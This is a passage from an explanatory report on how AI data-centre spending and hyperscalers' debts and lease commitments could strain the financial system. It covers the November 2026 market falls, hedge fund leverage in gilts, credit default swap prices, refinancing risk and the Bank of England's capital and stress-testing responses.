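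Circular investments can also make profits a poor guide to whether a company can meet its commitments. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI added $5 billion to its net income in the year to June 2026, mainly because of an accounting gain when OpenAI reorganised its ownership. That gain brought in no cash for chips or rent, so a test of whether a company can cover its commitments should use cash flow.

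### Reasons for concern and for confidence

The Bank of England warned, in remarks that Morningstar reported, that off-balance-sheet arrangements make future liabilities harder to assess. This is true even of Microsoft, whose disclosures are fairly good. Microsoft gives a single total of $501.9 billion for all payments due after June 2027, so nobody outside the company can calculate a coverage ratio for 2029.

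Leases also make spending harder to cut, because a tenant has to keep paying rent when demand weakens, whereas a company that builds its own data centres can stop building. A company can therefore report low capital spending and still have very high fixed costs.

*Financing the AI boom* judged in January that the risks to financial stability were moderate but that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. Share prices had risen far above what debt markets implied. Investors in some of the weaker companies have since become much more doubtful. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18%, according to Faisal.

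The first reason for confidence is that sales are growing quickly across many customers. Microsoft's backlog excluding OpenAI grew 28% in the year to December 2025, according to StatementDog. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that the number of customers paying by usage for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew more than 75% in the September quarter. That growth may be from a small base, but customers who pay by usage are better evidence of demand than an AI developer spending its investors' money.

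Demand for Microsoft's computing also still exceeds what it can supply, according to techstock01, and the company is getting more work out of its equipment. On its July results call, Microsoft said it had quadrupled the amount of Copilot work its systems could process since the start of the year. Better efficiency lets a company serve more customers without ordering more chips, but it also means each customer needs less computing.

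The strongest hyperscalers could also borrow much more. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes their conventional borrowing as manageable. Microsoft's recorded debt is about $40 billion, less than a quarter of its annual operating cash flow. The company said in October that it would consider more financing when the terms were attractive. It could also suspend its share buybacks, which used $22 billion of cash in the year to June 2026.

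Above all, Microsoft can cut later orders. According to 樊, about three-quarters of its capital spending in the September quarter went on short-lived equipment, mainly chips, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier. Only $29.8 billion of its purchase and construction commitments falls due after June 2027. If AI revenue fell short, Microsoft could reduce its spending sharply within about a year and easily afford its remaining rent.

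Oracle has less of this flexibility because so much of what it has committed to pay is rent. It could order fewer chips, but then it might have to pay for buildings it could not use. Its best option would be to find other tenants, which would be difficult if the whole industry needed less computing.

The evidence is therefore reassuring about Microsoft and worrying about Oracle, although both are probably in the Bank's $4 trillion total. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are likely to be in a position closer to Microsoft's because they have large businesses outside AI, but their heavier recent borrowing and negative free cash flow leave them with less financial slack than Microsoft. Cutting orders would help any of these companies pay what it already owes, but the chip makers, builders and power companies that expected the work would lose business.

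## How a shortfall would spread through the financial system

A hyperscaler could cause trouble in financial markets without missing a payment. If investors came to expect less revenue from AI, share prices would fall within hours, and within weeks weaker companies might struggle to borrow. Losses on loans would come later, if at all. The market falls of November 2026 provided evidence about the early steps in this sequence but very little about the later ones.

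### The November 2026 market falls

The first big fall came on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and closed nearly 12% below its record of 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies outside finance, lost $2.5 trillion of market value in a day. Democrats had won a sweeping victory, and investors feared they would slow data-centre construction. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the new US capacity expected in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

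A worse fall followed in the week to 20 November, when the Nasdaq Composite dropped about 10% and the S&P 500 more than 8%, according to CadNews' *Wall Street Review*. Analysts blamed tighter financial conditions and opposition to data centres, and a leadership shake-up at Nvidia added to the alarm. Nasdaq companies lost over $4 trillion of market value that week, a sum unrelated to the $4 trillion of hyperscalers' debts and commitments.

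Neither fall isolated the effect of weaker AI revenue. A pause in construction reduces what hyperscalers spend as well as what they can sell, whereas weak demand would leave them paying rent on data centres with too few customers. OpenAI's missed revenue goal in December was closer to a weak-demand shock, but most of the damage reported so far has been to Oracle.

### Falling share prices

Shareholders react first, because a share is a claim on future profits. In October 2025 the typical AI share cost 31 times the profit expected over the next year, compared with 19 times for the S&P 500, according to Bank of England staff. At 31 times expected profit, a company expected to earn $10 billion would be worth $310 billion. If investors cut their forecast by 20%, to $8 billion, and paid only 19 times profit, the company's value would fall by about half, to $152 billion.

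Share prices could still fall a long way. The Bank judged in November that they remained expensive on some measures even after the recent drops, according to Now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

Most shareholders have not borrowed to buy their shares, so losses would not make them default. But they may spend less, and companies may invest less. AI-related companies made up about 44% of the S&P 500's value in October 2025, up from 26% in late 2022, so a fall in their shares would hurt many American savers. The end of the dot-com boom contributed to a mild US recession, mainly through lower business investment. Weaker consumer spending and cuts to capital spending plans would be signs of a similar downturn.

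Lower share prices also make it harder for companies to raise money without borrowing. After a 20% fall, a company has to sell 25% more shares to raise the same sum. This matters little to Microsoft, but Oracle and the young cloud companies rely on selling shares for part of their funding.

### Hedge funds selling other assets

Hedge funds often invest with borrowed money, so a fall in share prices can force them to sell. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $300 million to buy $400 million of AI shares. If the shares fall 10% to $360 million, the fund still owes $300 million, so its own stake shrinks to $60 million. Its holdings are now six times its stake instead of four. To get back to four times, it has to sell $120 million of shares, three times what it lost.

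The fund's prime broker, the bank that lends to it and holds its securities, may insist on this by making a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. If the fund cannot pay, the broker can also lose heavily. The investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021 after failing to meet margin calls on its bets on technology and other shares, leaving the banks that had financed it exposed to losses.

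Some exchange-traded funds have to sell for a similar reason. A fund that promises three times the daily return of an index might hold $300 of exposure for every $100 of investors' money. If the index falls 5%, the exposure drops to $285 and the investors' money to $85. Three times $85 is $255, so the fund must sell $30 of exposure before the next day. Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey mentioned leverage in both hedge funds and exchange-traded funds at a Treasury Committee hearing in July (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

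A fund under pressure often sells whatever it can sell quickly at a fair price, which may be government bonds rather than the shares that lost money. Stress can therefore spread to gilts (UK government bonds) even though the British government has nothing to do with data centres.

Gilts have their own weakness because hedge funds borrow heavily to buy them. The funds mostly use repo, which works like a secured loan: the fund sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. The lender may advance a little less than the bond is worth, a difference called the haircut. With a 2% haircut, a fund needs only £2 million of its own money to hold £100 million of gilts. If the gilts lose 1% of their value, the fund loses half of that £2 million. If lenders also raise the haircut to 4%, the remaining £1 million supports only £25 million of gilts, and the fund must sell about three-quarters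 of its holding or find new money.

Hedge funds' borrowing in the gilt repo market reached a record of nearly £100 billion in November 2025, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. A small number of mostly US-managed funds did most of this borrowing and had to renew the loans very often. The danger is that forced sales would push gilt prices down further and raise the government's borrowing costs, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*.

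The clearest sign of this channel would be a sharp rise in gilt yields on a day when share prices plunge. Investors usually buy safe government bonds when shares slump, which lowers yields, so a rise would suggest that some investors badly needed cash. Another sign would be a wider gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell gilts.

Hedge funds sold in November, cutting their risk in shares during the first week at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. They lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November, their worst week since April 2025, Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025* reported. The Bank of England found that gilt and gilt repo markets kept working well and that dealers' price gaps stayed within their historical range.

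French government bonds fared worse. The Bank's market contacts suggested that hedge funds cutting their leverage had contributed to the rise in French yields. The Bank also pointed to fiscal and political uncertainty in France, and did not attribute the rise to losses on AI shares. The episode shows that hedge funds can amplify a fall in government bond prices.

By 23 November hedge fund leverage was at a five-year low, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*. The Bank still called it "elevated by historical standards". The two are probably describing different borrowing. Hedgeweek's account concerns US shares, while the Bank was discussing government bonds, where net repo borrowing had fallen only somewhat since July. If so, fewer funds are left that could be forced to sell AI shares, but the danger in gilts has hardly changed.

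### Wider credit spreads

Lenders gain little if a borrower does better than expected, but they can lose a lot if it fails. When expected AI revenue falls, bond investors therefore demand a higher credit spread from companies that need that revenue to repay their debts. They worry less about companies such as Microsoft that could repay theirs from other businesses.

That is roughly what happened in November. Spreads on investment-grade bonds rose by only 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10% from its peak, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). Spreads on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the rating scale, passed 1,200 basis points. On the $305 billion of bonds that the Bank expects hyperscalers to sell in 2026, an extra 11 basis points would cost about $340 million a year, which these companies would barely notice.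 Both spreads cover all industries, so the high CCC figure also reflects borrowers with no link to AI.

Prices for insuring individual AI companies' debt show a similar split. The Culled Criterion's *The AI Boom Now Has Two Markets. Only One Is Flashing Red* gives credit default swap prices for late November. The last column uses the rough method used earlier for Oracle, which assumes lenders lose 60% of their money in a default.

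| Company | Price, basis points | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied yearly chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 356 | $356,000 | 5.9% |
| SoftBank | 501 | $501,000 | 8.4% |
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | $1,314,000 | 21.9% |

SoftBank is a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI. The Culled Criterion is an AI-assisted site and a weak source, but its Oracle figure matches other reports, and its CoreWeave figure is consistent with the roughly 18% yield on CoreWeave's bonds. The Korea Times reported that CoreWeave's price had already hit a record on 5 November. As with Oracle, the implied chances of default are probably too high.

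Demand for this insurance had been growing before the falls. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* reported in October that investors were buying swaps on big technology companies to protect themselves in case the AI boom reversed. Such hedging can raise the price of insurance, but CoreWeave's bond yields suggest that investors also have doubts about the company itself.

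This channel would threaten the $4 trillion only if spreads widened a lot for the hyperscalers themselves. If Alphabet and Amazon had to pay two percentage points more on new bonds, or could not sell a new issue at any reasonable price, the trouble would have moved beyond the weaker borrowers.

### Refinancing for SPVs and weaker operators

Higher spreads hurt a company once it has to replace its existing debt. For example, a data-centre operator that earns $250 million a year before interest and owes $2 billion at 8% pays $160 million in interest and has $90 million left. If it has to refinance at 18%, the interest rises to $360 million and it cannot pay, even though its data centres are as busy as before.

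Special purpose vehicles vary in how much they need to refinance. One with a 15-year lease and a 15-year loan can repay its lenders gradually from the rent and may never have to refinance. A developer with a three-year construction loan needs a new loan to replace it when the building opens. If spreads have jumped by then, the owners may have to put in more money, or the bank may have to extend a loan it had expected to be repaid.

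A hyperscaler's guarantee or backstop can keep such a project going, but it shifts the financial strain to the hyperscaler. Alphabet had $43.8 billion of credit backstops for data-centre projects around the end of June. If several of those projects lost their funding at once, Alphabet could owe money on backstops that had cost it nothing until then, while its own borrowing was becoming more expensive. Guarantees and backstops are the commitments in the Bank's total that could turn into payments most quickly if expected revenue fell.

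Higher interest rates and tighter financial conditions had limited smaller firms' ability to raise money even before the election, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Shares in Applied Digital, which has sold high-yield bonds to build data centres, fell more than 14% at one point on 5 November. A falling share price is only indirect evidence that a company cannot borrow. Better evidence would be postponed bond sales, construction loans that banks extend, or lenders demanding a hyperscaler's guarantee where they previously accepted a lease alone.

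### Losses at banks and funds

When AI borrowers default, banks lose money directly or through the private credit funds they lend to, and can spread the effects by cutting other lending. If a bank with £13 of capital for every £100 of risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk) loses £1, the remaining £12 supports only about £92 of those assets at the same ratio. Unless the bank can raise money, use a buffer or wait for new profits, it has to reduce its assets, and the loans it declines to renew may be to builders or restaurants that have never used much AI. Private credit funds whose investors ask for their money back must limit withdrawals or sell loans that few people want to buy.

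Having many lenders helps because each takes a smaller loss. The Bank of England made this point in December 2025 about two US corporate defaults, which had limited effects even though many kinds of investor had lent to the companies. It also warned about opacity. If lenders don't know who holds the bad loans, they may become wary of every bank or fund that might hold them.

There was little sign of this channel in November. UK banks had low impairments, meaning they expected losses on few loans, and their gross lending to UK households and businesses was 9% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). But it is too early to treat these figures as evidence that banks have avoided harm, because the third quarter ended before the market falls and loan losses usually take months to appear.

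### Why the Bank judged the spillovers limited

The Bank found that vulnerabilities it had already identified amplified some market moves, including when hedge funds cut their borrowing. The damage mostly stayed within the markets where it began. Gilts traded normally, and the UK financial system as a whole remained resilient.

Several features of the falls probably limited the damage. Investors lost money mainly on shares, most of which they had bought without borrowing. Highly rated companies could still borrow cheaply. Share prices also recovered part of their losses within days, which eased the pressure on funds to keep selling.

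The judgement is a little less certain because the Financial Policy Committee met on 19 November, a day before the end of the worst week for shares. Bank staff could update the text before it appeared on 26 November, but the press accounts do not show how much of it they changed. The committee had also judged in September that interconnected vulnerabilities had become more likely to cause harm.

According to Morningstar, the Bank still warned that in a more severe shock than November's, losses on shares could lead global investors to cut their positions in other markets, "including sovereign debt markets". This caution seems right because no hyperscaler missed a payment in November and no large guarantee is known to have fallen due. The falls showed how investors respond to bad news about AI, but not how lenders would respond to AI losses.

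AI investment has also supported global growth. On 9 November Bailey said that it was helping the British economy to do better than expected, particularly in business services, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He said it could become a threat if markets overvalued the returns, profits arrived late, or the public lost trust. The spending therefore supports growth now but increases the losses that a disappointment would cause. The ECB took a similar view in November, praising AI's potential for growth while warning that share prices depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

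### How AI borrowing could raise interest rates

AI investment could make borrowing more expensive in Britain even if nothing goes wrong. Hyperscalers, chip makers and developers compete with governments, homebuyers and other companies for the world's savings. If demand for savings grows faster than supply, lenders can charge a higher real interest rate (the rate minus inflation). Because investors move money between countries, American borrowing for data centres can affect rates in Britain.

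The Bank said that AI investment "may be contributing" to this pressure, but did not estimate how much. It attributed the rise in UK yields mainly to investors expecting higher policy rates because of energy prices and resilient growth. AI may also have contributed by supporting that growth, but the conflict in the Middle East is a more obvious cause. In November the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee raised its main interest rate to 4% (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026).

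Households feel the effect mostly through mortgages. The Bank estimates, according to Now Finance, that about 6.5 million UK households face higher monthly payments over the next three years. The median increase is £100, smaller than the increases of 2023 and 2024. About a million households that last refinanced before rates began to rise in 2022 face a median increase of around £200 a month in the coming year. These figures cover every cause of higher rates, and nobody has published the share that comes from AI.

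A small rise in interest rates is expensive for the government because its debt is so large. An increase of 0.1 percentage points on £3 trillion of debt would eventually cost £3 billion a year. The cost would build up slowly because most gilts pay a fixed rate until the government replaces them. Higher interest bills would also make the government less able to support the economy in a crisis, including one that began with AI.

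A collapse in AI investment would ease this pressure. Companies would want less capital and real rates might fall, which would help some mortgage borrowers, but workers in the affected industries would lose their jobs. In the first days of a panic, hedge funds selling gilts could push yields up, so the government might pay more to borrow during the shock and less afterwards.

### The Bank's stress exercise and its work on market leverage

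The Bank's most direct response is its exploratory stress exercise on private markets, which is under way, with the final report due in the first half of 2027. The exercise looks at what happens when banks, investors and fund managers all respond to a severe stress at once. A plan that works for one firm, such as selling loans to other funds, can fail if every firm has the same plan.

The exercise concentrates on finance for UK companies, so it will probably be more useful for understanding how private credit behaves than for testing the $4 trillion of debts and commitments. An AI scenario would have to include the mostly US loans that depend on rent from hyperscalers.

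Progress on leverage in markets has been slower. The Bank's July report described a significant rise in hedge fund leverage in shares and the risks this poses for prime brokers. Stephen Blyth, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, told the Treasury Committee that rules on repo haircuts or margins would be very effective, because a fund that faces no haircut can borrow almost without limit. Bailey also preferred to use market rules, but said the Bank's ideas had received mixed responses.

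### Lower capital requirements for UK banks

On the day it published the $4 trillion estimate, the Bank proposed to reduce the capital that major UK banks must hold, which it measures mainly as Tier 1 capital divided by risk-weighted assets. The committee had lowered its benchmark for this ratio from around 14% to around 13% in December 2025, and the new proposals would bring actual requirements into line with the lower benchmark.

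Capital requirements would fall by 60 basis points for the largest domestic banks and by an average of 30 for major banks, according to CFi.CN's *英央行降低资本要求释放1750亿贷款 银行股大涨* (2026). Together with earlier changes to the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets without adjusting for risk, the average reduction would be about 50 basis points. With a reduction of that size, a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need £1 billion less capital. The regulator plans to consult on the details in the first half of 2027.

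The argument for easing is that banks that lend mainly in the UK have to hold too much capital under the present rules. They hold extra capital because their loans are concentrated in one country, and they also hold the 2% countercyclical buffer against a UK downturn. Recent stress tests did not show that these banks faced greater cyclical risk than others. Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reported the Bank's estimate that its wider reforms could create £175 billion of additional lending capacity.

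Banks might use the money for dividends and share buybacks instead of lending it, as Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) notes. Lending was already growing while banks paid money out to shareholders, which suggests that a shortage of capital was not holding them back. In July, Bailey had rejected the idea that banks have a fixed amount of capital, arguing that profitable banks can reinvest their earnings to support more loans.

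The Bank opposes much deeper cuts to capital requirements, warning that they would risk financial instability and could undermine international standards. According to CFi.CN's *英央行拟降银行资本要求 释放分红放贷空间* (2026), it also said that banks with less capital would lose the market's confidence sooner when they made losses, and that households and companies would eventually pay more to borrow.

The November proposal to ease requirements covers domestic lending, so it gives banks little direct reason to finance American data centres and is less at odds with the warning about AI debt than it looks. The leverage ratio is more relevant. Committee members agreed in July to correct an anomaly that affected domestic banks, but some did not support the rest of the package, which also slightly lowered requirements for other banks. They were concerned that those banks could then lend more to hedge funds. Most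 members thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and the committee planned more work on market leverage before finalising the changes.

The committee also kept the countercyclical buffer at 2%. It can release the buffer in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses without cutting their lending. This is the Bank's most useful tool if an AI shock reaches UK banks, but it does not help hedge funds, private credit funds or the hyperscalers.

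### Bailey's letter to the G20

Most of the companies and lenders involved are outside the UK, so the Bank depends on other countries to act as well. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators but cannot make binding rules. On 31 August he wrote as its chair to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies, as SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026) reported.

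Bailey warned in the letter that several weaknesses, including stretched AI valuations, left markets open to a correction. He also pointed to the debt in circular investment deals. But most of the two-page letter concerned cyberattacks, as did the practical advice that SiliconANGLE describes. Bailey urged firms to install security patches faster, prepare for failures at several institutions or suppliers at once, and make sure they could rebuild critical systems from empty machines.
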